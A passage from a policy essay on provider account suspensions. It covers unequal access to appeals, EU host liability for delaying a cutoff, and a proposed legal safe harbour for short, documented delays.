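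Large customers will still have account managers, and some people will always know someone at the company. Dunnagan had a viral post and could reach someone at Google DeepMind directly, as Sharma pointed out, while most users have only the appeal form. Giving every established customer the same written deadlines would make this difference in access matter less, particularly if providers published their results separately for large and small accounts.

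### Liability for leaving an account running

A provider that delays a cutoff could face a lawsuit from the victim of an attack. In the EU, a host that knows about illegal content can lose its legal protection if it doesn't act quickly. A provider's lawyers may therefore prefer to close the whole account immediately, especially if the contract protects the provider from most claims by the customer.

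Under this procedure, a provider can immediately disconnect a server that is being used for an attack, then give its reasons in the same minute. The remaining risk is that a provider gives a warning first because it thinks delay is safe, and the customer then harms someone.

Legislators could protect providers from liability for a short, documented delay in cutting off a customer, if the delay was reasonable given what the provider knew at the time. This would resemble Balkin's proposal to tie platforms' legal immunity to fair procedures. The protection should not cover a provider that ignored evidence of an attack, or excuse a provider from compensating a customer it suspended carelessly. Otherwise, providers would have little reason to investigate either kind of mistake.
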